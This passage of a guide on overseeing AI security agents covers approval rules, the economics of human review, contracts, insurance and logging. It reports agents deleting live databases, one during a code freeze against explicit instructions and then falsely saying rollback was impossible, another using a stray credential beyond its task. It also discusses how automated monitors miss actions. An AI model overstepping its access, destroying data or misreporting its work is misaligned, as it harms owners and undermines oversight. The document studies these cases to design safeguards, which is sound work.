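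### Sorting the actions

The first step is to list everything the agent can do. The list has to be based on the agent's tools and credentials, because its instructions cover only what somebody wants it to do. If its account has permission to wipe volumes, wiping belongs on the list even if nobody intends to ask for it. Isolating one server and isolating forty need separate entries, even though they take the same command.

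The operator and the client then rate each action on three points:

- Reversibility: whether someone can restore the earlier state, how long that takes, and whether anyone has tried it.
- Reach: how many systems and people the action affects, including customers who have never heard of the agent.
- Cost of delay: what the client loses if the action waits ten minutes, or until the next morning.

With these ratings, they can choose one of four rules for each action:

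- Prior approval: the agent does nothing until a person agrees, so silence means no.
- A veto period: the agent announces the action, waits for a fixed time and goes ahead unless someone objects, so silence means yes.
- Later review: the agent acts at once, and a person checks the action afterwards.
- Prohibition: the agent cannot take the action at all, preferably because it lacks the permission.

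A person can review actions afterwards if they are easy to undo and affect little, but prior approval is better for actions that are hard to undo and can wait. A veto period, after which the agent goes ahead unless someone has objected, is useful when waiting does little harm but work would pile up if approval requests went unanswered, for example when an agent clears out old files. The operator should prohibit actions that are hard to undo and that the agent has no real need to take.

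None of the four rules works well for actions that are both urgent and hard to undo, such as shutting down a hospital system during an attack. The best arrangement is probably to require prior approval from someone on duty who can answer within a minute or two, and to have a written rule for what happens if that person doesn't answer in time.

Railway, which hosts other companies' software and databases, uses two of these rules. According to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), customers have 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, even when a program requested it. This works much like a veto period. Railway also prohibits AI agents from using its command for deleting single files, which does not run when an agent calls it.

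For the security agent in the invented case, the result might look like this:

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Reach | Cost of delay | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate an employee's laptop | Yes, in minutes | One person | High during an attack | Later review |
| Isolate up to five servers in ten minutes | Yes, but customers lose service meanwhile | Some customers | High during an attack | Later review, within the hour |
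| Isolate more servers than that | Yes, with the same drawback | Much of the business | High during an attack | Prior approval |
| Delete suspicious files that it has already quarantined | Only during the veto period | Usually one server | Low | Veto period of three working days |
| Wipe a storage volume | Only from a copy | Every customer with data on it | Low once the server is offline | Prior approval, after making a copy |
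| Delete backups or logs, or extend its own permissions | Often not | The whole client | None | Prohibition |

### Operator or client

The operator's analysts can see the evidence behind a proposed action, and some work at night. The client knows its own business, including when its backups run, and bears most of the loss if the action is wrong. It therefore makes sense for the operator to approve urgent, reversible actions and for the client to approve anything that destroys its data.

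The choice of who approves an action affects who is accountable for mistakes. If one of the operator's own analysts approves a mistaken isolation, the operator can hardly blame the agent. If an employee of the client approves a mistaken wipe, the operator will argue that the client accepted the risk, which could reduce the compensation the client receives.

The strength of that argument depends on what the employee knew. Jenkins and colleagues write that a real overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge of the situation, the authority to act and procedures to follow. They warn that another company may control the logs the overseer needs. An employee who receives only the message "Wipe volume 7?" has the power and authority to refuse but doesn't know enough to decide. An operator that sends such messages should not expect much protection from the employee's answers. A usable request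 shows the evidence, what the action will change, how to undo it and what will happen if nobody replies.

Even when a person approves the agent's actions, the operator also remains responsible for the list of actions that need approval. In March the agent wiped the volume without asking anyone, so the client would want to know who decided that wiping needed no approval. In IT Brew's *Who's accountable when there's an AI disaster?*, Nathan Olson of the consultancy Baker Tilly says AI problems usually start with "unclear ownership and human over-trust". Each action that needs approval should therefore have a named approver and a deputy.

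### What review costs and what it saves

Approval takes time and money, so the operator needs to know whether it prevents enough mistakes to be worthwhile. Suppose an agent proposes 200 isolations a month across all the operator's clients. Ten are wrong, and each mistake costs 20,000 euros. Having a person review all 200 costs 98,000 euros a month in labour and delay, or 490 euros per proposal.

| Share of wrong isolations that reviewers catch | Wrong isolations carried out | Loss from them (euros) | Cost of review (euros) | Monthly total (euros) |
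|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 10 | 200,000 | 0 | 200,000 |
| 80% | 2 | 40,000 | 98,000 | 138,000 |
| 49% | 5.1 | 102,000 | 98,000 | 200,000 |
| 20% | 8 | 160,000 | 98,000 | 258,000 |

The break-even rate is the cost of review divided by the loss without review. Here that is 98,000 divided by 200,000, or 49 per cent. Below that rate, the operator and its clients together would lose less money if nobody reviewed the isolations.

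The table assumes that reviewers never refuse a correct isolation. If they refuse two of the 190 correct ones, and each refusal lets an attack spread, costing 50,000 euros, the total cost rises by 100,000 euros. Even reviewers who catch 80 per cent of the mistakes would then cost more than they save.

The table also adds together costs that fall on different parties. The operator pays the reviewers, but its clients suffer most of the damage from wrong isolations, so an operator that considers only its own budget will want less review than its clients do.

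### How well people review

According to research that Baum and colleagues draw on, people who supervise automated systems find monitoring the hardest part of the job to keep doing well, because their attention drifts and they get used to anomalies. Approving an agent's requests is a similar task, and recent figures on coding agents suggest that many people do it badly.

Most of the figures concern Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which normally asks its user before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 93 per cent of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 per cent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most requests are probably harmless. But a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests, and 62 per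 cent of users have at some point used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

Users seem less likely to review each action individually as they gain experience. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a repost of Anthropic's findings from February 2026, reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions and experienced users in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so some of them may have changed how they supervise it rather than stopped supervising it.

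Anthropic also measured mistakes directly in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. It hired them through a research vendor for a coding study and did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, one approval request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the request did no damage. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. About 17 per cent refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent did after 50 or more earlier requests.

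With a catch rate of 13.6 per cent, the monthly total in the example rises to 270,800 euros, 70,800 more than with no review. But the figure may not apply directly to security analysts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if they approved a bad command. A team that reviews 200 isolations a month sees about seven a day, far fewer than the dozens of requests a developer may click through. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with an automated check.

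An operator can measure how often its own reviewers catch bad proposals in the same way, by mixing harmless fake proposals with the real ones. It needs a fair number of fakes. If reviewers catch 12 of 20, their true rate could plausibly be between 36 and 81 per cent, too wide a range to show whether it is above the break-even point. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to roughly 50 to 70 per cent.

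#### Fewer and better requests

Users of Claude Code reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent submits for approval, but only 3 per cent of its requests to take single actions. Some will reject a plan because they prefer another design, not because it is dangerous. Even so, the difference suggests that people think harder about a whole plan than about each command in a long series.

Reviewing only the proposals most likely to be wrong can also save money. Suppose 40 of the 200 isolations concern servers that run unusual jobs, and five of the ten mistakes are among them. Reviewing those 40 costs 19,600 euros. If reviewers catch four of the five mistakes, the monthly total is 139,600 euros, almost the same as if equally good reviewers checked all 200 proposals. The break-even rate falls from 49 to just under 20 per cent. Reviewers may also examine each proposal more carefully when they see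 40 instead of 200.

#### Automated checks

Claude Code replaces most approval requests with an automated check, in which a separate AI model assesses each risky action before it happens. In the experiment, this check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, possibly according to the task.

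In an earlier test on 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the check missed 17 per cent. According to Anthropic, the check usually detected the danger in these missed cases but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the code's history.

Anthropic's check would have had particular trouble with the backup in the invented case. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands, not their results, to keep the agent or hostile text from manipulating its decisions. If the agent had looked up where the files were going, the check would not have received the answer. An automated check for a security agent should therefore have its own access to facts such as the backup schedule.

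Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems a business runs on. An operator can use an automated check for ordinary actions and have people review the few that could ruin a client.

### When one mistake is irreversible

The break-even point for review depends on how much a mistake costs. One isolation proposal in 20 is wrong, and each wrong one costs 20,000 euros, so an unreviewed proposal costs 1,000 euros on average. Reviewing a proposal costs 490 euros, so review has to prevent nearly half of that average loss to break even.

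If the agent also proposes five wipes a month and one in a hundred is wrong, the operator would see a mistake only about once every 20 months. But if a wrong wipe costs 900,000 euros, as much as the client lost in March, each unreviewed wipe costs 9,000 euros on average. If review again costs 490 euros per wipe, it pays for itself if reviewers catch 5.4 per cent of the wrong wipes, so even reviewers as poor as Anthropic's testers would be worth paying.

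Reviews that are good value on average still don't protect the client well enough. If they catch 13.6 per cent of wrong wipes, the other 86.4 per cent go ahead. A copy of the volume that someone can restore within hours would greatly reduce a 900,000 euro loss. There should be such a copy even when a person has to approve the wipe.

A good record is also weak evidence when mistakes are this rare. An agent that gets one wipe in a hundred wrong has about a 55 per cent chance of getting through its first year of 60 wipes without a mistake. An operator that drops the approval rule after a year without mistakes may therefore be relying on luck.

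### Three agents that broke live systems

In the following cases, agents destroyed data using access that they already had or could easily obtain. The owners all recovered their databases, but recovery isn't always possible. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season, leaving the show unable to air.

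#### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells an agent that writes and runs software from plain-language descriptions. Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing the agent when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to Fortune (2025), this happened during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any changes to the live system. The agent also had instructions not to proceed without human approval.

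So an approval rule existed, but no technical barrier enforced it. Replit had also not separated the development database from the one with real data. Afterwards the agent wrongly reported that Lemkin could not roll the database back, but he recovered the data himself.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted responsibility. He wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible", and the company began to separate the two kinds of database automatically. NDTV reports that he also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. A refund would do little for a customer whose data was permanently lost, because the price of the tool doesn't reflect the value of the data.

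#### DataTalks.Club, early 2026

Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course website DataTalks.Club, was using Claude Code to move another of his sites to Amazon's cloud. He wanted the two sites to share infrastructure. The agent had advised against this, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*. During the move, the agent erased the live course platform, along with two and a half years of data and the recovery snapshots. Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation unable to distinguish what was real from what was safe to delete.

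The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud systems. Terraform's "plan" step lists the changes and its "apply" step carries them out, so a person can check the list in between. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev, who blogs as alexeyondata, describes letting the agent run both steps instead of reviewing the plan himself. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), an automatically generated entry in a database of AI incidents, lists manual review and backup validation as the missing safeguards.

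In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev takes responsibility and does not blame the AI. Responsibility was easy to assign because he ran the agent and owned the data. If he had been a contractor, the skipped plan would have been his client's best evidence that he was careless.

#### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database on Railway with a single command. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, some rental firms could not find records for customers arriving to collect their cars.

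When a credential failed during a routine task, the agent found another on the user's machine and used it to delete a volume. Nobody had given the agent that credential for this job, but Railway's system had no way to detect that. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that the credential gave access to everything in the customer's account. A narrower type existed, but Railway had not made it obvious which type to choose.

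Railway's website gave people 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but the agent sent its command to Railway's API, the interface for programs, which deleted volumes at once. The command also made the backups appear unavailable. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, complained in a post quoted in 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that there was "No confirmation step". The agent had a broad credential, and its command went through without a delay or an approval.

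Nobody accepted full responsibility. Crane blamed the whole industry for connecting agents to live systems too quickly, and contacted lawyers. Tom's Hardware wrote that Railway "appears to admit some culpability" in its account. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to its API. The rental firms, like the owner of the photographs in the invented case, are several contracts away from the companies that could have prevented the damage.

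Railway's delay would have helped only if someone had noticed the deletion in time. The deletion happened on a Friday, so a 48-hour delay would have ended on Sunday. A company that doesn't monitor its systems at weekends needs a longer delay.

#### What the cases have in common

No reviewer saw the deletion beforehand in any of the three cases. The cases are therefore evidence that approvals were missing, but little evidence of how well approvals work. They are also a poor guide to how common such damage is, because they drew publicity. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused harm without an attacker, but Cyera sells data security, and a count alone doesn't show how many agents caused no harm.

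### Other safeguards that approval needs

Requiring approval prevents a mistake only if somebody anticipated the action and the reviewer notices the mistake. Several other safeguards limit the damage when either condition fails.

Least privilege means giving the agent only the access its task needs. Crane says in The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* that written instructions to an agent are "advisory, not enforcing", which applies to all three cases. Railway offers credentials for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and a client can insist that the operator's agent gets the narrowest. Somebody also has to remove old credentials from places the agent can read, or it may find one with wider access, as the agent did at PocketOS.

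Limits on scope and spending catch actions that do harm only when they add up. The rule about five servers in ten minutes is a scope limit, and in March it would have left 35 of the 40 servers running while someone looked at the alarm. An agent that can rent cloud servers should also have a daily budget. Like the stop mechanism, these limits have to be outside the agent.

The operator can first rehearse a dangerous action on a copy of the client's system to see whether it would, for example, delete a table that customers use. But rehearsal fails if the agent mistakes the live system for the copy, and Grigorev's accident began with that kind of confusion. The two systems therefore need different credentials, not just different names.

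A client should not rely on a rollback it has not tested. It should keep backups in an account that the agent's credentials can't access, and periodically restore one to measure how long that takes. Lemkin's agent reported that a rollback would not work, and he was lucky to have tried it anyway. Restore time also affects how reversible an action is, because a hosting company that takes four days to restore a volume may lose customers who would have stayed if it had taken four hours.

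The client should also be able to stop the agent without first reaching the operator. The simplest way is to issue all the agent's credentials itself and keep the power to revoke them. But a client that panics and cuts off its security agent during a real attack may make the attack worse. The parties can reduce that risk by providing a read-only mode in which the agent can still send warnings.

A stop control is most useful against a series of mistakes. Crane's database was gone within nine seconds, too fast for anyone to press a stop button.

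## Dividing the risk by contract and insurance

Approval rules and backups make costly mistakes less likely, but the developer, the operator and the client still have to agree who pays when one happens. They usually do this in two contracts, one for the developer's sale of the agent to the operator and one for the operator's sale of its service to the client.

### How losses get stuck between two contracts

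The client has no contract with the developer, so it normally claims its loss from the operator, which then tries to recover the money from the developer. The operator may not recover everything it owes the client. For example, the operator might promise the client careful work but buy the agent "as is", meaning the developer promises nothing about the agent's quality. If the agent then makes a mistake, the operator may owe the client compensation but have no claim against the developer.

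The operator can avoid this with back-to-back terms, which promise the client no more than the developer has promised the operator. These terms protect the operator but leave the client with the loss. In the invented case, the client pays the operator eight times what the operator pays the developer, so the client can fairly expect a better promise than the operator got.

The contracts can also stop matching after they are signed. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let the company change its terms on 30 days' notice, while an operator's contract with a client may run unchanged for years. Anthropic's European customers also have to take disputes with the company to an arbitrator in Dublin, under Irish law. If a client sued one of these customers in a German court, the court and the arbitrator could reach different conclusions about why the agent wiped a volume, and the customer could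 lose both cases.

### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms contain

Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, the customer decides what access, authority and instructions an agent gets, and is responsible for the actions it takes on the customer's behalf. The customer must also oversee the agent in a way that suits the task and its possible consequences, including by setting limits and reviewing actions. This duty applies whether or not the agent is high-risk under the AI Act, but the customer owes it to OpenAI, so an operator's client cannot enforce it.

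That clause covers OpenAI's own agentic features. A developer that builds a separate agent on an OpenAI model will depend more on the general services agreement. A version of that agreement for American government buyers (OpenAI, 2026) makes the customer responsible for all activity under its account, including activity by users of the customer's own application.

In the May 2025 version of the agreement, OpenAI promised that its services would broadly match their documentation and otherwise supplied them "as is". The agreement capped each side's total liability at what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months, except in cases such as gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A version dated 1 January 2026 has since replaced it. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, quotes the new version's exclusion of indirect losses, and the site's automated summary gives the same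 twelve-month cap.

Anthropic's terms do not mention agents' actions, but they make the customer responsible for all activity under its account and for judging where human review is appropriate. Anthropic supplies its services "as is" and limits each side's liability to the fees paid in the previous twelve months. The limit has no exception for gross negligence, although it applies only as far as the law permits. For trial features, the limit in Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* is 1,000 dollars or twelve months' fees, whichever is lower. An operator should therefore find out whether its agent relies on a feature that is still in beta.

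Both companies promise to cover claims against their customers only if the claim is that the service or its output infringes intellectual property, so they would not cover a claim over a wiped volume. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement also required customers to cover third-party claims related to their own applications. If the owner of the photographs had sued OpenAI over an agent built on its model, the agent's developer would have had to pay for OpenAI's defence.

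### The report about "solely responsible" customers

*It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (9 November 2026), an article by the American law firm Dickinson Wright, reports that "one of the biggest builders" of agents has changed its Commercial Terms. The business customer is now "solely responsible" if the builder's AI makes a mistake.

The report appears to be correct, and the company is almost certainly Meta. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms*, published shortly before the terms were due to take effect on 30 October 2026, quotes the same words. Under the clause, customers also take on every risk from the AI features and the content those features produce.

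The clause is narrower than the report might suggest, because Meta's Commercial Terms govern the business use of Meta's own products, such as Facebook pages, advertising and WhatsApp Business accounts. They would not apply to a security agent that the operator buys from someone else. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement already used similar wording, making customers "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs".

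Meta's separate terms for its Business Agents, which answer customers' questions, go further. National Law Review gives the example of an agent that misstates a shop's refund policy on WhatsApp. The shop may face a claim from its customer and also have to pay for Meta's defence, but it can recover little from Meta. According to ConductAtlas, before the October update Meta's total liability was capped at the greater of 100 dollars or the past twelve months' payments.

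| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's actions | Customer is responsible | Customer is responsible for all activity under its account | Customer is "solely responsible" for AI features |
| Quality | Matches the documentation, otherwise "as is" (May 2025) | "As is" | "As is" |
| Indemnity | OpenAI covers intellectual property claims | Anthropic covers intellectual property claims | Customer covers claims from its use of Business Agents |
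| Cap | Twelve months' payments | Twelve months' fees | 100 dollars or twelve months' payments, whichever is greater (before October 2026) |

Companies sometimes change such terms under pressure. Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns* reports that OpenAI narrowed a new waiver of legal claims on 18 November, hours after the magazine asked about it. But businesses still give up certain claims arising from their own Business Agents, so the risk from those agents remains with them.

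### Who controls the agent

Suppliers mainly argue that they do not control how customers use their products. A model developer does not know whether its model is drafting emails or wiping disks. It cannot see the client's backup schedule or withdraw a permission that the operator has granted. OpenAI's clause on agents follows this reasoning, since it begins with the customer's decisions about access and authority. Suppliers also point to price, because one that charges a few thousand euros a year cannot insure every customer's business, especially if one faulty update could harm many customers on the same day.

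Customers reply that they control the permissions but not the model. National Law Review points out that Meta builds and controls its model, while the business using it has the least insight into its behaviour. *Agentic AI* (2026), an article by the international law firm Clifford Chance, adds that a customer may bear the whole loss even if it configured the agent correctly.

Each argument holds for a different kind of mistake. The operator should pay if it gave the agent a dangerous permission that the agent didn't need. But if an agent with suitable permissions ignores a clear instruction, the supplier shouldn't be excused just because it doesn't control permissions. Standard terms rarely distinguish between these mistakes.

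In the invented case, the agent mistook a backup for an attack, which points to the developer, and it had permission to wipe volumes without asking, which points to the operator. The parties could agree beforehand that the developer is responsible when the agent departs from its documentation, and the operator is responsible for the agent's permissions and approvals. They would still have to prove what caused the loss, but they would know which causes each of them was responsible for.

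### The clauses to settle

Clifford Chance thinks customers may be able to negotiate better terms for expensive or custom-made agents, though perhaps not for off-the-shelf tools. The operator and the client usually have more room to negotiate with each other. The operator should then ask the developer for promises that match those it makes to the client, or at least know which ones it failed to get.

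#### What the agent may do

Operators will generally prefer a broad **scope of authority**, such as permission to take all measures needed to protect the client's systems, because nobody can list every attack in advance. Under that wording, however, the operator could argue that the client had authorised the wipe, so a client is safer with a fixed list of systems and actions. The list is usually better for an agent, because the parties can enforce it through credentials. The contract could let a named employee of the client extend the list in an emergency. It should also state that technical access does not extend the agent's authority. Otherwise an agent that finds a stray credential, as at PocketOS, might appear to have permission to use it.

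The operator's internal policy or an annex to the contract can list the actions that need approval. Operators have reason to prefer the policy, which they can change quickly when attacks change. With an annex, the client can claim for breach of contract if the agent skips an approval, without proving that anyone was careless. The annex seems worth the inconvenience, provided that two named people can amend it in writing without renegotiating the whole contract. It should also specify what an approval request must contain and who bears the risk once the client has approved one.

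The usual options for the **standard of care** range from "as is", through reasonable skill and care, to a guaranteed result. No sensible operator will guarantee that its agent never isolates the wrong server. Reasonable care is the natural middle position, but the operator could argue that it carefully chose and monitored a good agent, so the mistake was not its own. The client can prevent this with a clause that makes the operator answer for the agent's actions as if its own analysts had taken them. It is reasonable for the operator to bear this risk, even if agents make strange mistakes that no analyst would, because it chose to use an agent and presumably saves on analysts' wages.

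#### When the model changes

Suppliers want to be free to **change the model** because they have to fix security problems and cannot maintain an old version for every customer. ConductAtlas quotes a term in OpenAI's agreement that lets a customer leave after an update that materially reduces the service. The customer has five business days from OpenAI's notice to decide, and must then give thirty days' notice.

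That right doesn't help much with agents, because a new model that isolates servers more readily may leave the client worse off without losing any functions. Clients will want advance notice, time to test the new model on a copy of their systems, and the option of keeping the old one for a few weeks. A workable compromise is to let the developer install security fixes at once but, after a change of model, keep the agent in read-only mode until the operator has tested the new model. The operator can promise this only if the developer tells it about the change.

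#### After something has gone wrong

Without a contractual right to see the agent's logs, a client may be unable to find out what the agent did. Clifford Chance lists the absence of this right among the gaps in older technology contracts, along with the lack of rights to suspend an agent or get the supplier's help in an investigation. Operators and developers have legitimate reasons to be cautious about sharing logs, which can contain other clients' data or trade secrets. The contract could give the client a record of every command the agent ran on its systems and have an independent expert examine the confidential material.

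**Cooperation after an incident** is hard to get without a contract clause, because the operator's lawyers may advise it to say nothing that could become evidence against it. The client still needs facts within hours to repair its systems and inform its customers. The contract can set a deadline, such as 24 hours for a first account, and state that giving the facts does not admit liability. It should also set a price for the help or make it free. The developer needs to promise the operator the same cooperation, since the operator may not be able to explain the agent's behaviour alone.

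#### Who pays, and how much

An **indemnity** is a promise to cover another party's specified losses. Suppliers usually limit it to intellectual property claims, but a security firm's client is more likely to want cover for claims by its own customers. The operator may fear that the client will settle those claims too generously because the operator is paying. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this in their own indemnities by controlling the defence and the settlement talks, and an operator can ask for the same control. The parties also need to decide whether the indemnity counts towards the liability cap. Anthropic's terms exclude it from the cap, so Anthropic's protection against copyright claims can be worth far more than a year's fees.

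Contracts usually cap the supplier's liability at one year's fees, which keeps the price low and prevents one mistake from ruining the supplier. But the fees don't reflect how much damage the agent could do. A better starting point is the largest loss the agent could cause with its credentials. The parties can then agree a separate, higher cap for damage caused by the agent's actions and keep the ordinary cap for everything else.

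The exclusions matter as much as the cap. Clifford Chance point out that suppliers usually exclude lost profits, lost data and indirect losses, which are the losses a faulty agent is most likely to cause, for example when a coding agent deletes a database. Anthropic's wording lists lost data as an example of indirect damage. A customer might argue that the cost of restoring a wiped storage volume is a direct loss and therefore recoverable, but the dispute could take years to resolve. Stating in the contract that restoration costs count as direct loss is cheaper.

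### How the loss falls in the invented case

The client has lost 900,000 euros. Suppose both contracts cap liability at one year's fees. The client can then recover 240,000 euros from the operator and bears the other 660,000 itself. The operator can recover 30,000 euros from the developer and bears the remaining 210,000.

If the cap between operator and client is one million euros, the operator pays 900,000 euros and the client recovers its whole loss. The developer's contract has not changed, so the operator still gets 30,000 back from the developer and bears the remaining 870,000.

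These results depend on several assumptions:

- The operator broke its contract with the client, and the developer broke its contract with the operator.
- Both contracts allow recovery for every part of the loss, up to the cap.
- The caps equal a full year's fees, even though the agent has been in service only since January.
- The client did nothing that reduces its claim, such as neglecting its backups.
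- Nobody was grossly negligent, everyone can pay, and there are no legal costs or insurance payments.

The table shows what happens when some of them change.

| Terms | Client bears (euros) | Operator bears (euros) | Developer bears (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year's fees in both contracts | 660,000 | 210,000 | 30,000 |
| One million for the client, one year's fees for the developer | 0 | 870,000 | 30,000 |
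| One year's fees, but the developer sold the agent "as is" and broke no promise | 660,000 | 240,000 | 0 |
| Only fees already paid, after three monthly payments under each contract | 840,000 | 52,500 | 7,500 |
| One million for the client, but half the loss is lost profit and the contract with the client excludes it | 450,000 | 420,000 | 30,000 |

Anthropic's cap, in the fourth row, is based on the fees paid in the previous twelve months, so it is lowest at the start of the contract, when the customer has the least experience with the agent. To avoid this, a client can ask for a minimum amount or for a cap based on the fees due in the first full year.

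The last row shows that an exclusion can remove much of the benefit of a generous cap. With a cap of one year's fees, the same exclusion would have changed nothing, because the remaining 450,000 euros would still have exceeded the cap.

Raising the client's cap to one million euros moves 660,000 euros of the loss to the operator. If such an incident had a one in a hundred chance of happening each year, this would cost the operator an average of 6,600 euros a year, or 2.75 per cent of the client's fee. The client would probably be glad to pay that much more. But a small operator could not safely plan around the average. If a faulty update caused the same loss at 20 clients in one night, and all had this cap, the operator would owe 18 million euros. A high cap protects the client only if the operator can pay, so the client should ask about the operator's finances and insurance before relying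 on it.

### What a contract cannot do

A contract generally binds only the parties that agree to it. The owner of the family photographs never accepted the operator's liability cap, so the cap does not limit any claim the owner may have against the operator. The law of damages determines whether the owner has such a claim. The client and the operator can agree which of them finally pays, but they cannot waive the owner's rights.

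Hill (2026), in *NY Enforcer Flags Product Liability Risk For AI Agent Makers*, reports a senior New York enforcement attorney's warning that an agent's terms of service might not fully protect its makers if it mishandles users' money. Consumers who accepted the terms might still sue the makers under product liability law.

Contracts cannot remove duties imposed by statute either. Two companies may agree that the operator will handle all security reporting, but an authority can still hold the client responsible for its own duties under NIS2. The client may then be able to claim its costs from the operator. It may not be able to pass on a fine, because some legal systems do not let companies shift penalties to others. (The AI Act does allow some of its duties to move by contract, for instance when a company puts its name on another's high-risk system.)

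A contract cannot always exclude liability for gross negligence, which roughly means carelessness so serious that any competent firm would have seen the danger. Whether it can do so depends on the law that governs the contract, and may differ between standard and negotiated terms. Clifford Chance says that some jurisdictions also forbid companies to exclude liability for death or injury caused by negligence, or for breaches of certain consumer and data protection rights.

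This could change the result in March. Suppose the developer had warned the operator in writing that the agent mistook backups for attacks, and the operator had still let the agent wipe volumes without approval. If a court found this grossly negligent and set aside the operator's cap of one year's fees, the operator would owe the full 900,000 euros. The developer's cap would still apply, so the operator would recover only 30,000 euros from the developer.

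### Whether insurance would pay

Insurance can cover losses that the contracts leave with one party. Whether a policy covers an agent's mistakes depends on what it defines as an insured event, so a company cannot tell from the policy's name.

The operator's professional liability insurance is the first policy to check. Such policies cover claims that a firm did its work badly, which would include the client's claim. But they often exclude liability that a firm takes on only by promising more than the law requires. If the operator guarantees a result or gives a broad indemnity, the insurer may refuse to pay for the additional liability. The operator should therefore show the insurer the draft contract before signing it.

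Cyber insurance typically pays for restoring data and for income lost after an attack. In March there was no attack, and the agent used valid credentials, so a policy that requires unauthorised access might pay nothing. Some policies also cover accidental system failures, but the insurer could argue that the system did not fail, since it carried out exactly the commands it received. The client's own cyber policy has the same problem, and it may not cover mistakes by a supplier.

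Either kind of policy may contain an AI exclusion, and its effect depends on the wording. An exclusion for any loss arising from the use of AI could remove cover for the operator's whole service. An exclusion limited to AI-generated content might leave the wipe covered, although an insurer could argue that the command was AI-generated content. Insurance sold specifically for AI may also have gaps. A policy against copyright claims or poor accuracy may not cover a deleted volume, and a policy that requires human approval for deletions may not pay if the agent acted without it.

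The amount of insurance cover should match the contract. If liability to the client is capped at one million euros, the operator in the hypothetical case bears 870,000 euros. If its policy pays at most 500,000 euros, the operator must pay at least 370,000 euros itself.

The cap still matters when the client is insured. An insurer that compensates the client will usually take over the client's claim against the operator, but it can recover no more than the client could have. With a cap of one year's fees, the most it can recover is 240,000 euros. The insurer may therefore charge more or refuse cover if it learns that the client has accepted a low cap.

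Before the agent goes into service, the operator and the client can each send their insurer a short description of an incident like the one in March and ask for a written answer on whether the policy would pay.

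## Keeping records and reporting incidents

A contract can make the developer pay if the agent doesn't behave as documented, and the operator pay if it gave the agent too much permission. Either rule works only if someone can show, perhaps years later, what the agent did and on whose authority. The companies also need those records within hours, because some laws require them to report an incident within a day.

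### What to record for each action

For every action that changes something on the client's systems, the operator should be able to produce seven facts:

- Identity: which agent acted, through an account that no person and no other agent uses.
- Instruction: the goal, the standing instructions and any notes from earlier tasks that the agent relied on.
- Permission: which credential the agent used, who issued it and for what purpose.
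- Model version: the exact version of the model, and of the software and settings around it.
- Tool call: the command as the agent sent it, with its target and the time.
- Approval: who agreed and what that person saw, or which rule let the agent act alone.
- Effect: what changed on the client's system, for example which volume disappeared and whether a copy existed.

Shared credentials are the most common reason the first fact goes unrecorded. Suppose that in March the agent and the operator's six analysts had all used one administrator account. The client's storage system would show only that this account wiped the volume. The operator could not prove that the agent did it, and the developer could reply that an analyst may have typed the command. A separate account for the agent costs almost nothing and would show whether the agent issued the command.

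An incident record should include the model version as well as the product's name, because a developer can change the model without changing the name. If the developer replaced the model a week after the incident, an expert who repeats the test on the new one may find that it recognises the backup correctly. Without a record of the earlier version, nobody could then tell whether the error came from a fault in the old model or from the operator's instructions.

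The operator's records alone also can't prove what effect the agent's action had. The agent's log may show that a command succeeded, but only the client's storage system shows what was on the volume. The two companies should synchronise their clocks to avoid disputes about whether an approval came before or after the wipe.

In *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission forum, Sirkkavaara (2026) argues for recording each action because steps that are harmless individually can be harmful together. For example, an agent that reads data, exports it and deletes the original may pass the check on each step. He develops an open-source tool for such records, so he has an interest in the argument, but the example is sound. Remy Wehrung replied that the more basic question is why anyone granted those three permissions together. The entry on permission should therefore include the reason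 for granting it.

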